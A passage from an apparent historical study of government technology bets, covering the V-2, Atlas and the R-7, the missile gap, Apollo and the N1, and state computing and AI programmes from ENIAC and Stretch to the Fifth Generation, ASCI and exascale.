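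The programme survived partly because nobody in the German war economy could keep weapons priorities stable. Whenever too many weapons had reached the top priority level, officials created a higher one. Dornberger also changed his case for the missile as circumstances changed. In early 1940 he proposed to hit warehouses, airfields and railyards. In June 1941, after the air force had lost many bombers over Britain, he offered the missile as a way to bombard London. On 20 August 1941 he presented it to Hitler, who called it "of revolutionary importance" and asked for hundreds of thousands a year. Planners soon found that building that many would take up Germany's entire aircraft industry. Hitler still withheld the order for mass production until the missile had been proven. Two launches failed in the summer of 1942, a third missile flew 190 kilometres on 3 October, and he approved production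 that December.

In his memoirs, Dornberger gave later historians a different account, in which Hitler's doubts held the weapon back until a meeting in July 1943. He left out the August 1941 meeting and his own warnings of a missile race. Neufeld finds that the struggle over priority delayed the missile itself by a few months, perhaps a few more, and that engineering caused the long delays. The wartime files are biased too, because Hitler's words at the 1941 meeting survive in a note by Dornberger, who needed them to win resources. The note is good evidence that the meeting took place but weaker evidence of Hitler's exact words.

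Hitler had asked why the army was building a factory for a weapon it had never tested. His question was reasonable, because in the winter of 1943–44 launch crews found that the V-2 tended to break up as it fell back through the atmosphere. A factory finished on Dornberger's schedule would therefore have turned out defective missiles.

Ord says the V-2 cost more than the Manhattan Project. Neufeld puts the cost at around 2 billion marks, or about $800 million at the wartime exchange rate, which is less than half the Manhattan Project's cost. But the V-2 was probably the larger bet relative to the size of the economy. It took over 1 percent of a year's German output, which was very roughly 150 billion marks, compared with about 0.75 percent of a year's American output for the bomb.

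Germany fired about 3,000 V-2s at London and Antwerp, at a cost of about 670,000 marks each. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld estimates that the missiles killed about 5,000 people. At least 10,000 concentration camp prisoners died as a result of the programme. The programme's own managers took up the proposal to use camp labour in the spring of 1943, before the SS had much control over production. The missile achieved little militarily. Neufeld considers it a breakthrough that came too early, because it needed nuclear warheads and far better guidance to be worth its price.

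### The American refusal of 1947

American officers saw at once that a ballistic missile could carry an atomic bomb. In April 1946 the Army Air Forces hired the aircraft company Convair to study a missile with a range of 5,000 miles. They cancelled the project, called MX-774, in July 1947.

Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, attributes the decision to budget cuts and technical problems. Cuts at the end of 1946 had reduced the service's missile funds from $29 million to $13 million, and the $22 million proposed for the following year could not cover every project. General Benjamin Chidlaw, who had to choose among them, wrote that MX-774 did not promise "any tangible results in the next 8 to 10 years". His staff argued that the rocket's alcohol fuel was too weak for such distances and that nobody knew what material would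 let a warhead survive the heat of re-entry.

*The V-2 and Project MX-774*, from the San Diego Air & Space Museum, adds another cause, the influence of officers who preferred bombers with crews. There is some evidence for this too, as a Convair official who lobbied in Washington came away believing that some air force leaders had no use for a vehicle without a cockpit. But the air force kept two winged missiles that also lacked cockpits. One, the Snark, was in service for just four months in 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*. Chidlaw's forecast held up much better than his choice of missile. The Atlas, America's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), flew ten years after his order and entered service twelve years after it, though cancelling its forerunner presumably helped make him right.

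In March 1947 General Ira Eaker told Congress that an effort on the scale of the atomic bomb project, at $250 million a year, could produce a 5,000-mile missile in five years. Nobody took up this chance to bet heavily on missiles. The plan the air force adopted seven years later cost $1.5 billion over five years, almost exactly Eaker's total of $1.25 billion after adjusting for inflation.

### Why lighter warheads changed the answer

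The price had barely changed, but the missile would now carry a far more powerful bomb. In 1953 the mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the government on nuclear weapons, told Air Force officers that a thermonuclear bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen, could weigh less than a ton and be ready by 1960. He expected it to explode with the force of a million tons of TNT, about 50 times that of the fission warhead then planned for the Atlas missile, which Convair had been studying again since 1951.

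That October, Trevor Gardner, the civilian in charge of Air Force research, set up a committee under von Neumann, code-named Teapot. It reported on 10 February 1954. Until then the Air Force had wanted half of its missiles to land within 1,500 feet of the aiming point, which no guidance system could do at that range. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so fifty times the energy reaches about 3.7 times as far. A missile could then miss by about 5,500 feet, just under a nautical mile, and do the same damage. The committee accepted even larger misses, of two or three nautical miles, which makes most sense for targets the size of a city.

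A lighter warhead also meant a smaller rocket. General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the programme, testified that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines, while Atlas flew with three engines at a quarter of that weight. Engineers had also begun to solve the heating problem. In 1952 H. Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory, worked out that a blunt nose would survive re-entry better than a sharp one, because it pushes a shock wave ahead of it that carries away much of the heat.

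Von Neumann's committee relied on a prediction that a lightweight thermonuclear bomb would work. The United States first tested one on 1 March 1954, nearly three weeks after the committee's report, and it exploded with almost three times the expected force. On 19 March the Secretary of the Air Force ordered the service to go ahead with the Atlas missile.

The committee's main justification for hurrying was the Soviet threat, but its finished report reveals little about how it reached its view of that threat. The members conceded that the intelligence was too thin for a definite estimate, and wrote only that they could not rule out a Soviet lead. Gainor, drawing on a biography of Schriever, shows that this wording was a compromise. The first draft had been stronger, and von Neumann, who still wanted a sharper warning, added a personal statement. Gardner had also chosen members who he hoped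 would win over sceptical officers. Two of them, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, owned the company that gave the committee its technical support and later helped manage the missile programme. The committee is therefore poor evidence of independent opinion, but its technical case was sound, and a physicist at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute, reached similar conclusions at about the same time.

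Historians still disagree about how much the new bomb mattered. Edmund Beard argued in the 1970s that it was a false issue, because lighter fission bombs had been foreseeable since 1948 and the real obstacle was the Air Force's attachment to aircraft. Gainor replies that Beard ignored the new bomb's greater explosive power, which allowed missiles to be less accurate. Gainor's argument is stronger, but someone still had to advocate for the new weapon, and Gardner arrived only with the Eisenhower administration.

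### Atlas, Titan and concurrency

On 14 May 1954 the Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority, according to the service's official history, *Ballistic Missiles in the United States Air Force* (Neufeld 1990). Schriever ran the work from a new office in California, the Western Development Division. At first he needed many other offices to approve his plans, but in November 1955 the Pentagon accepted a reform that cut the number of reviewing authorities from 42 to 10.

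Schriever used concurrency on a large scale. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, by October 1954 his staff had a calendar of "decision dates" that scheduled test sites, ground equipment and crew training alongside the missile's components. Bases and crews would be ready when the missile was if everyone met the dates, but if the design changed late, the builders had to change the bases too.

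He protected himself against failure by paying for alternatives. Atlas had an unusual body, with a metal skin so thin that it needed internal pressure to keep its shape. In 1955 the Air Force began a second ICBM, the Titan, with a more conventional structure and different contractors. Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020) quotes a historian who describes the same principle applied within a missile, with a separate contractor for each major subsystem. When critics called the second missile wasteful, Gardner answered that it insured against failure and gained time through competition.

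Titan, the backup missile, proved hard to cancel. In September 1956 the Air Force's senior council wanted to save money by dropping it. Schriever objected that the two missiles now shared so much subsystem testing that ending Titan would delay Atlas, and the council cut a group of Atlas missiles instead. His office had asked for $1.67 billion for the 1958 fiscal year and came down to $1.34 billion. That was nearly 0.3 percent of GDP, not far below the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

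The version of Atlas meant for service began its test flights in April 1959, and Jacob Neufeld records three failures in a row before the results improved. Schriever's program still put the missile into service that year, at least as quickly as the Teapot committee had forecast. Gainor gives that forecast as six to eight years, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) gives it as five to six.

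This speed caused problems at the launch sites. Engineers kept improving Atlas while contractors were building bases for it, so the missile went into service in three versions that needed different protection against a nuclear blast. Crews had to pump liquid oxygen into it just before launch, which was slow and dangerous. By 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was explaining to Congress why he preferred the solid-fuelled Minuteman. In 1965 the Air Force retired Atlas after about six years of service and the first Titan after about three.

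Schriever's office delivered an ICBM in five years, when a complex weapon normally took eight to ten, and official reviewers decided that the time saved had justified the method. But if the Soviet Union was not about to deploy a large missile force, the Air Force did not need that speed and had bought an expensive fleet it could have skipped.

### The R-7 and Sergei Korolev

The Soviet government approved its own ICBM, the R-7, on 20 May 1954, six days after Atlas received its top priority. Neither government knew about the other's decision. Gainor, relying on archival work by the historian Asif Siddiqi, describes a Soviet path to the ICBM much like the American one, although American writers long believed that the Soviets had pursued it steadily since 1946. Stalin cared more about bombers and nuclear weapons. Between 1947 and 1949 his government spent nearly seven times as much on nuclear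 weapons as on missiles, and it dissolved its high-level missile committee in 1949.

Sergei Korolev, the R-7's chief designer, had survived arrest in the purges of the 1930s and spent much of the war working as a prisoner. He met Stalin only once, but he had his own design bureau near Moscow and the backing of the armaments minister, Dmitri Ustinov. After Stalin's death in March 1953 and a Soviet thermonuclear test that August, he persuaded the new leaders to cancel a medium-range missile, the R-3, so that he could concentrate on an intercontinental one.

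Korolev had planned for a three-ton warhead. The physicist Andrei Sakharov then estimated that the Soviet thermonuclear bomb would weigh five or six tons. He based this on a design that later failed, but Korolev had already enlarged his rocket, the R-7, to carry the heavier bomb. Meanwhile, American designers were shrinking Atlas. The R-7 was awkward as a weapon because it needed huge exposed launch pads and took a long time to fuel, but it was an excellent launcher for spacecraft. It put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October 1957, and its descendants still carry crews.

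### The missile gap

In March 1957 American intelligence analysts had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, but they guessed that it would have one in service by 1960 or 1961. The Soviet ICBM, the R-7, made its first successful flight on 21 August 1957. Moscow announced it on the 26th, which some later accounts mistakenly give as the date of the flight. Declassified national estimates show that the forecasts rose quickly after Sputnik. The belief spread that the Soviets would soon have far more missiles than the United States.

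| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | First 10 in 1959, possibly 100 a year later and 500 within two or three years |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

American analysts sharply cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers on 21 September 1961, to between 10 and 25, after satellites had photographed much of the country. Popular accounts often say that the Americans discovered in June that the Soviets had only four ICBMs, but four is the number at Plesetsk, the one operational base. Khrushchev had decided against building the R-7 in quantity and was waiting for a better missile, the R-16, whose first prototype had exploded on the pad in October 1960 in the Nedelin disaster.

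The analysts could not see how many missiles Soviet factories were producing, so they had been estimating how many the factories could produce. Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. The armed services also interpreted the same limited evidence in ways that suited them. In August 1960 the US Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have about 50 ICBM launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force, which would operate the American ones, expected 200.

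The effect on spending was immediate. In the summer of 1957, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson had planned to limit spending on strategic missiles to $1 billion a year and had lowered Titan's priority. On 5 October, the day after Sputnik, he approved a force of four Atlas and four Titan squadrons. By March 1961 the approved force was 13 Atlas and 12 Titan squadrons, even after McNamara had cancelled two. The September estimate did not reverse the build-up. The United States already had several dozen ICBMs and went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen.

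The Atlas ICBM had held top priority for more than three years before Sputnik and first flew in June 1957. These dates don't support some writers' argument that fear of a missile gap brought the American ICBM forward by about five years. The false estimate of the gap led the United States to build more missiles, but the decision to develop one rested on the new warhead and on a vaguer fear of Soviet missiles. That fear was partly correct, because the Soviets did approve and fly an ICBM.

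### Apollo and the N1

On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out. The United States had then made only one human spaceflight, which lasted 15 minutes. NASA, the civilian space agency, took another year to choose a landing method, in which a small lander would separate from a mother ship in lunar orbit. Kennedy spoke in public about exploration and freedom. But in November 1962, in a meeting he was secretly taping, he told NASA's head, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." He wanted to beat the Soviets. Historians know this only because the recording survived, and few decisions were recorded this way.

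The Soviet leadership did not approve its own Moon landing programme until 3 August 1964, so for more than three years the Americans were competing with a country that had not committed to a landing. The Soviets also spent much less. Apollo cost about $25 billion, while figures published after the Cold War put the Soviet landing programme at about 3.6 billion roubles by the start of 1973. That is around $4 billion at the official exchange rate, though the rate is a poor guide to what roubles could buy.

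Both countries needed a giant rocket. NASA's was the Saturn V, whose first stage had five very large engines. Engines of that size were prone to violent pressure waves in the burning fuel. Engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale firings, sometimes setting off small bombs inside the combustion chamber, before they had a design that damped the waves. They also fired each complete first stage on a test stand before it flew.

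George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight at NASA in 1963, relied on this ground testing when he changed the flight plan. Wernher von Braun's team, many of them veterans of Peenemünde, flew new rockets with a live first stage under dummy upper stages, then added live stages on later flights. Mueller calculated that this would take too long. He ordered all-up testing, in which the first launch carries the real spacecraft and every stage is live. A successful flight then tests everything at once, but an early failure destroys the upper stages before they can be tested. This approach makes sense only if ground tests have already made early failure unlikely. Mueller had come from the missile industry, and the Air Force had launched its first Minuteman the same way.

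The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly on 9 November 1967, the same year as the Apollo 1 fire. The second shook badly and lost two engines in April 1968. NASA used the third to send three astronauts around the Moon that December, and Apollo 11 landed there the following July.

Korolev's Moon rocket, the N1, suffered from a quarrel over fuel. Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet designer of rocket engines, wanted toxic propellants that can be stored at room temperature, while Korolev insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen. Glushko refused to build the engines, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines. Kuznetsov could offer only much smaller engines, and the first stage needed 30 of them.

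If each engine has a 99 percent chance of working, five will all work 95 percent of the time, and 30 only 74 percent. The N1's designers knew this and gave it a control system that could shut down a faulty engine and the one opposite so that the rocket could fly on. This protects a rocket only when the failure stays confined to one engine. To save money and time, they built no stand for firing the whole first stage. Some of each engine's valves worked only once, so they fired a sample from each batch and installed the rest without firing them.

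The 30 engines therefore ran together for the first time in flight, on 21 February 1969, and a fire led the control system to shut all of them down. The second N1 fell back and destroyed its launch pad that July. The third rolled out of control in 1971, and the fourth broke up in November 1972, seconds before its first stage was due to finish its burn. Ground tests would probably have exposed some of these faults, though perhaps not the roll. Both countries flew with live upper stages from the start, but only the Americans had done enough ground testing to make this a reasonable risk.

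The two programmes also differed in who could settle disputes. Mueller could overrule von Braun. Mueller's programme director, General Samuel Phillips, had managed Minuteman under Schriever and brought with him the Air Force's system for controlling design changes. In the Soviet Union, the 1964 decree gave the landing to Korolev and a flight around the Moon to a rival designer, Vladimir Chelomei, who had his own rocket and his own patrons. Korolev died in January 1966, and his successor, Vasily Mishin, had less influence. The Soviet bureaus competed for the same scarce money and could refuse to cooperate. The United States had also paid for two missiles, Atlas and Titan, but one office ran both and could move parts and test results between them.

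The effects of management and money on the outcome cannot be separated, since the Americans had more of both and had begun work on their large engine in the 1950s. The Soviet leadership suspended the N1 in 1974, when Kuznetsov had improved engines ready for a fifth flight, and put Glushko in charge of the bureau. Kuznetsov kept dozens of the engines in storage instead of scrapping them. An American company bought some in the 1990s, and in April 2013 a pair of them lifted the new American Antares rocket into orbit on its first attempt. Another of the engines failed just after launch the following year.

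## Government bets on supercomputers and early AI

John von Neumann, whose committee argued for the Atlas missile in 1954, had already spent years promoting the electronic computer, which was also unproven. After the war he organised a project at Princeton to build a fast one, and weather forecasting was one of its three planned uses. Governments were the main early customers for such machines. *Funding the future* (Haddad, 2026) recounts how the US Army backed ENIAC, a room-sized calculator with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, in 1943, when the idea was untested. These purchases are the closest precedent for today's national AI programmes, because the buyers were also paying for more and more computation and expecting something valuable to follow.

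### Forecasting the weather

In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and von Neumann published the first weather forecasts made by an electronic computer. They had used ENIAC for 33 days and nights, and each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, points out that they were lucky, because their simple model, which treated the density of air as depending on pressure alone, happened to suit the eastern United States. The good results persuaded the American military and civilian weather services to set up a joint forecasting unit in July 1953. The unit began issuing computer forecasts in 1955, but these were disappointing at first and did not start to beat human forecasters until about 1960.

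In four of the five countries Yang compares, regular computer forecasts began in the year that the forecasters got their first machine: Sweden in 1954, the United States in 1955, Japan in 1959 and Canada in 1963. This correlation is unsurprising, because daily computer forecasts require regular use of a computer. Britain is more informative because its weather office got a machine in 1959 but did not issue regular forecasts until 1965. The British machine was about 40 times slower than the IBM computer that Japan bought the same year, and British forecasters had chosen a more demanding model. A new director, John Mason, ended the delay by announcing the service within about a month of his arrival, although his staff wanted another six to twelve months to introduce it safely. The forecast on the day of the press conference was the best for several months.

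Sweden's early start resulted partly from American export policy. In 1948 the State Department signalled that it would tightly control computer exports, so the Swedish state built its own computers. Its second computer, BESK, was briefly the fastest in the world. Sweden's civilian weather office thought computer forecasting was too experimental, but the air force agreed to pay for it because the cost was small compared with the military budget. When the United States relaxed its controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM crushed the Swedish computer industry.

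### LARC and Stretch

In 1955 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, invited bids for a powerful new computer. According to Smotherman's *IBM Stretch (7030)*, Univac promised to deliver the requested machine in 29 months. IBM offered to deliver a machine four to five times faster in 42 months, for $3.5 million instead of $2.5 million, but lost the bid. IBM then offered Los Alamos, the other weapons laboratory, a computer at least 100 times faster than existing ones. Los Alamos signed a $4.3 million contract in November 1956, with delivery due in 1960.

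Univac's machine, the LARC, cost $3 million and arrived 27 months late, in June 1960, according to a laboratory history quoted in *Univac LARC Links*. Cole, in *The Remington Rand Univac LARC*, dates the delivery to March. The machine met or exceeded every specification, and its 125,000 multiplications a second made it the world's most powerful computer. Yet it never became central to weapons work. Livermore's programmers wanted to write in Fortran, the new programming language, and nobody began negotiating for a LARC version until 1960. The first IBM 7090 arrived a month after the LARC and could run the laboratory's existing programs unchanged.

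IBM delivered its Stretch computer to Los Alamos in 1961. IBM had promised 100 times the speed of its 704, then its best scientific computer. Consultants who assessed Stretch that year found it about 35 times faster on many of the problems it was meant for, 50 times faster on some arithmetic and only five times faster on certain logical problems. It was more than 100 times faster in a few cases that needed its large memory.

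The main reasons for the shortfall were slow hardware and a complex design. Harwood Kolsky, who had come to the project from Los Alamos, reported in 1958 that the transistor circuits were at least two times slower than IBM had assumed, and that the memories were slower too. Stretch was designed to save time by fetching data and preparing instructions in advance. But when a program reached a branch, where the next step depends on a result, the machine had to guess which way it would go. A wrong guess meant undoing work, and some branches took almost ten times as long as a multiplication. The joint IBM and Los Alamos planning group had made the design more complex by settling most arguments in favor of including both proposals. Kolsky and a colleague began simulating the machine's speed only after the group had made many of these choices.

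In May 1961 IBM cut Stretch's price from $13.5 million to $7.78 million and withdrew it from further sale. According to IBM's history of the machine, the company lost money on every one it sold. But Stretch remained the world's fastest computer until 1964, and its circuits had let IBM deliver the profitable 7090 just 13 months after the first contract for it. The eight-bit byte, protection of one program's memory from another and several other Stretch ideas went into the System/360, IBM's main line of business computers. Thirty years after Stretch appeared, products based on the System/360 design brought in more than half of IBM's revenue.

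Stretch shaped the computer industry despite missing its target by a wide margin, while the LARC had little influence even though it met its specification. The laboratories had specified speed, but the LARC's usefulness depended on software, and Stretch's greatest value came from products that Los Alamos had never ordered.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the replies to it

In the 1980s three governments paid for large computing programmes that included AI.

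| | Fifth Generation (Japan) | Strategic Computing (United States) | Alvey (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1982–1992 | 1983–1993 | 1983–1988 |
| Budget | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | $1 billion | £350 million, shared by government and industry |
| Goal | A prototype computer that reasons from stored knowledge | Machines that see, hear, speak and think | A competitive information technology industry |
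| Technical wager | Logic programming on about 1,000 purpose-built processors | Chips, parallel computers and AI software advancing together | Joint research on chips, software, interfaces and AI |
| Management | A central institute, with new plans at each of three stages | A defence agency funding universities and companies | Joint projects between companies and universities |

Japan's trade ministry spent three years and more than a hundred committee meetings choosing the goal of its Fifth Generation computer project, according to Japanese accounts collected in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). Officials thought that Japan had caught up with foreign computer makers and should now do original, riskier work. The committee chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The project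 aimed to build a machine that used many processors at once to make between 100 million and a billion inferences, or applications of a rule, per second.

The announcement alarmed Japan's competitors. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the Fifth Generation as both a threat to American computer scientists and a way for them to get money from the government. Many members of Congress found it more alarming than the Soviet Union. Robert Cooper, the director of the defence research agency DARPA, used this fear and President Reagan's military build-up to sell a programme that his computing chief, Robert Kahn, already wanted. In London, the minister who announced the Alvey programme cited "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, *HL Deb 28 April 1983 vol 441 cc1063-9*, 1983). Margaret Thatcher's government disliked industrial subsidies, but *To every thing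 there is a season* (Georghiou, 2018) repeats a story that the head of the electronics company GEC persuaded her to accept Alvey.

Unusually for a race, Japan ran its programme openly. The ministry invited foreign institutes to take part and presented interim results at international conferences. The United States eventually spent more than twice as much on Strategic Computing as Japan spent on the project that had helped justify it. Roland and Shiman note that even some of the American programme's supporters thought Japan had been heading in the wrong direction before the United States responded.

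### Why ordinary processors beat the logic machines

By 1992 Japan's institute, ICOT, had a working parallel machine. An evaluator in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* credited it with 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. But the machine had almost no market, because ordinary processors were improving so quickly. Chip capacity was quadrupling every three years, or about a hundredfold in ten. A specialised processor could therefore lose even a large advantage before its designers finished it. Makers of ordinary processors could also spread the cost of each design over a huge number of customers.

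In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) grants that critics could call trying to leapfrog these processors naive, especially as Japanese companies had little experience designing their own. He saw a deeper difference in the approaches to parallel computing: ICOT started from an ideal language and built hardware to suit it, while its competitors gradually added parallel features to ordinary hardware and familiar languages. Their customers could keep most of their old software.

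The project also had problems with its own software. Prolog, the logic language that ICOT started with, had no built-in way to run several parts of a program at once, so researchers had to develop another language, KL1. Large KL1 programs ran properly only on ICOT's own machines. After the main project ended, the ministry had to pay for two more years of work to adapt the software for ordinary computers.

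Parallel computing itself did not fail. Supercomputers in the following decades also used thousands of processors at once, but most of these were ordinary processors doing arithmetic.

### What Strategic Computing and Alvey produced

Strategic Computing, which Levin and Maas cite as a misjudgment, began with two conflicting plans. Kahn's plan was a pyramid with better chips at the bottom, then parallel computers, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. He wanted research results to determine the program's direction. Cooper needed something to show Congress, so he promised three military products on a timetable: a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a battle-planning system for the navy. Both men left in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long.

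The greatest technical disappointment was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. DARPA wanted a general version that could work in any field, but researchers succeeded only with ones customised for particular tasks. Computer vision also fell short, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. But speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and the navy received two useful planning systems. Roland and Shiman also report a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, was valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI. The group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had feared that the programme would lead to autonomous weapons, but the programme never got far enough to test how DARPA would have handled that danger.

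As hopes for machine intelligence faded, Stephen Squires, who managed the computer hardware work, focused on building a machine by 1996 that could perform a trillion operations a second. DARPA stopped promoting Strategic Computing and moved its efforts into a broader federal programme for high-performance computing. Government auditors reported in 1993 that DARPA had overemphasised hardware and favoured two suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines, and that software was still too primitive to make the new parallel machines useful. Squires lost his post that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding.

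British researchers called their AI work "intelligent knowledge-based systems" because a damning government review in 1973 had made the term "artificial intelligence" a liability. Georghiou, who helped write the evaluation of the Alvey programme, judges that the programme largely met its technical aims and trained a large community of researchers. The industrial results were poor. The government would pay only for research well short of a marketable product, and few companies were willing or able to develop the results further. A requirement to buy British hardware delayed one project, whose researchers compared the British machine to a Trabant and its American rival to a Ferrari. The main industrial partners, including GEC and Plessey, continued to decline.

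### Who judged the programmes

The people who evaluated these programmes often had close connections to them. Bibel (1992) begins *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* by describing his dealings with the project's researchers, then praises their work. Another evaluator called it "a superb result". Tick, who had spent a year at ICOT on a grant, gives it as his opinion that ICOT's greatest success was training researchers and introducing them to colleagues in other companies and countries. These evaluations are good evidence of what the machines could do, but weaker evidence of whether the project was worth its cost.

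Participants may also revise a programme's aims after the fact. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say that making Japanese industry more competitive was never a goal of the Fifth Generation. The accounts in Kahaner's summary partly support this, because they describe a deliberate shift from catching up industrially to contributing to science. But Japanese writers close to the project wrote those accounts after it had failed to produce commercial machines. The project had a weakness even as a scientific contribution, because foreign scientists could hardly benefit from software that needed an ICOT machine.

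DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, then withdrew its support. Its computing director feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to the files, and found more and better documents in former employees' garages and attics. Their criticism is credible because they had little reason to please DARPA by the end, although they warn that veterans of the programme disagreed even about its goals. The Alvey evaluation deserves trust because its evaluators, from two universities, followed the programme as it happened, from 1983 to 1990, and reached a gloomy conclusion.

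### ASCI: replacing nuclear tests with simulation

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Its laboratories still had to certify every year that ageing weapons were safe and would work, and in the mid-1990s the Department of Energy began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to simulate the explosions instead. According to *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), the target came from an early calculation at Livermore, which found that sufficiently accurate three-dimensional simulations would require more than 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Livermore's best computer at the time could perform 13.7 billion operations a second.

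That meant an increase of about 7,300 times in ten years. If computing power doubled every 18 months, as a common version of Moore's law predicts, it would grow only about a hundredfold in that time. ASCI needed it to double roughly every nine months. The deadline was due to expected staff departures rather than a foreign rival. The laboratories needed scientists who had worked on real tests to check the simulations against old test results, and those scientists were expected to retire or leave within about ten years.

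Planners set successive speed targets of roughly 2, 3, 10, 30 and 100 teraflops, listed in Netlib's *U.S. Department of Energy's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative*. To reach them, they connected thousands of commercial processors, which the personal computer market had made cheap. They spread orders for early machines at the three weapons laboratories among Intel, IBM and SGI-Cray. Rewriting old programs to run on so many processors cost $100 million a year, according to Route Fifty's *Supercomputing's next frontier strains software* (1999).

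ASCI reached its target in 2005, a year later than its published plans had called for. That October, Livermore commissioned Purple, a 100-teraflop IBM machine with more than 12,000 processors. BlueGene/L, installed the same year, used more than 131,000 slower, low-power processors to reach a peak of 360 teraflops.

The costs are harder to judge. In May 1998 Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998) reported planned spending of nearly $2.5 billion through 2004. In June 1999 *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the figure at $5.2 billion. The two totals may not cover the same things, but the auditors also found that the estimate for 1996 to 2001 alone had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. The department did not track the cost of individual projects. A year earlier, the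 auditors had found its supercomputers running at an average of 59 percent of capacity, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (1998), so it did not need the new machines to relieve a shortage of capacity.

Larzelere, an early ASCI leader whose book Livermore commissioned, writes that the programme had met all its major goals by 2005. Outsiders can confirm the speed of the machines, and the auditors agreed in 1999 that suppliers had met most of the delivery milestones. But for most of the hundreds of other milestones, the department had not defined what would count as success. The most important claim, that the simulations correctly predict how an ageing weapon would explode, cannot be checked against a new full-scale test. It rests on old test data, smaller experiments and the judgment of people inside the programme.

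### Exascale and the limit on power

The next big target was an exaflop, a million trillion operations a second. In 2008 a DARPA study group led by the computer scientist Peter Kogge examined whether such a machine could exist by 2015. It found that electricity was the main obstacle. Machines based on expected improvements in existing designs would need hundreds of megawatts, and even the group's own most ambitious design needed about 70. The Department of Energy settled on a goal of roughly 20 megawatts, which would cost around $20 million a year. To meet it, engineers would have to get 50 billion operations a second from every watt.

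The department again funded several approaches, paying competing chip and computer makers for early research through programmes called FastForward and DesignForward. In 2017 it awarded $258 million to six companies, which had to cover at least 40 percent of their projects' total cost. In its own 25-year record of ASCI and its successor, the department calls this kind of joint procurement "a dramatic success" (U.S. Department of Energy, 2023).

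The results support some of that praise. In May 2022 Frontier, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise with AMD chips at Oak Ridge, reached 1.1 exaflops on the standard benchmark using about 21 megawatts. This was seven years after the date Kogge's group had considered, but very close to the power target. Aurora, which uses Intel chips, shows why the department wanted more than one supplier. Its designers planned a much smaller machine for 2018, then started again when Intel dropped the chip that design depended on. Aurora passed an exaflop only in 2024, using almost 39 megawatts.

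China was building towards the same speed under American export controls. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The following year China introduced Sunway TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast and used Chinese-designed processors. Chinese engineers had already been developing their own processors for years, but the ban gave the government another reason to pay for them, as the American controls of 1948 had in Sweden. By 2021 there were reports of two Chinese exascale machines. China did not submit them to the public ranking, so outsiders had to rely on research papers. One team that year described a calculation running at 1.2 exaflops on a new Sunway machine, using less precise arithmetic than the ranking requires. China may well have reached exascale before Frontier did, but outsiders cannot make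 a proper comparison without results from the standard test.

### Performance targets and ideas about intelligence

ASCI and the exascale programme met their headline targets, though late, while the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing failed to produce the thinking machines they had promised. One reason is that a target for speed lets engineers change their methods. ASCI's managers could accept Purple's 12,000 processors or BlueGene/L's 131,000, since either machine could do the calculations. They could also tell how far they had to go, whereas Strategic Computing's managers could not have said how close they were to machine intelligence. In 2000 Mark Seager of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that a new 10-teraflop machine put ASCI halfway to its goal on a logarithmic scale.

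The Fifth Generation project did have a target range for inferences per second, and it reached the lower end. But that speed mattered only if AI mainly needed fast logical deduction. If it didn't, the project could hit its target and still not produce a useful machine. Arithmetic speed was a safer measure because weapons designers, weather forecasters and many others already had uses for it.

The speed programmes also had an easier task because they were trying to accelerate an existing trend, while machine reasoning had no comparable trend in 1982. Computer power had been rising for decades, and the commercial market paid for much of the progress.

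Weather forecasting was a better test of computers than speed alone. From the mid-1950s, American forecasters scored their computer forecasts against the weather that followed. The scores showed that the early forecasts were poor and that faster machines and better models later improved them.

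## Which institutional features went with large bets

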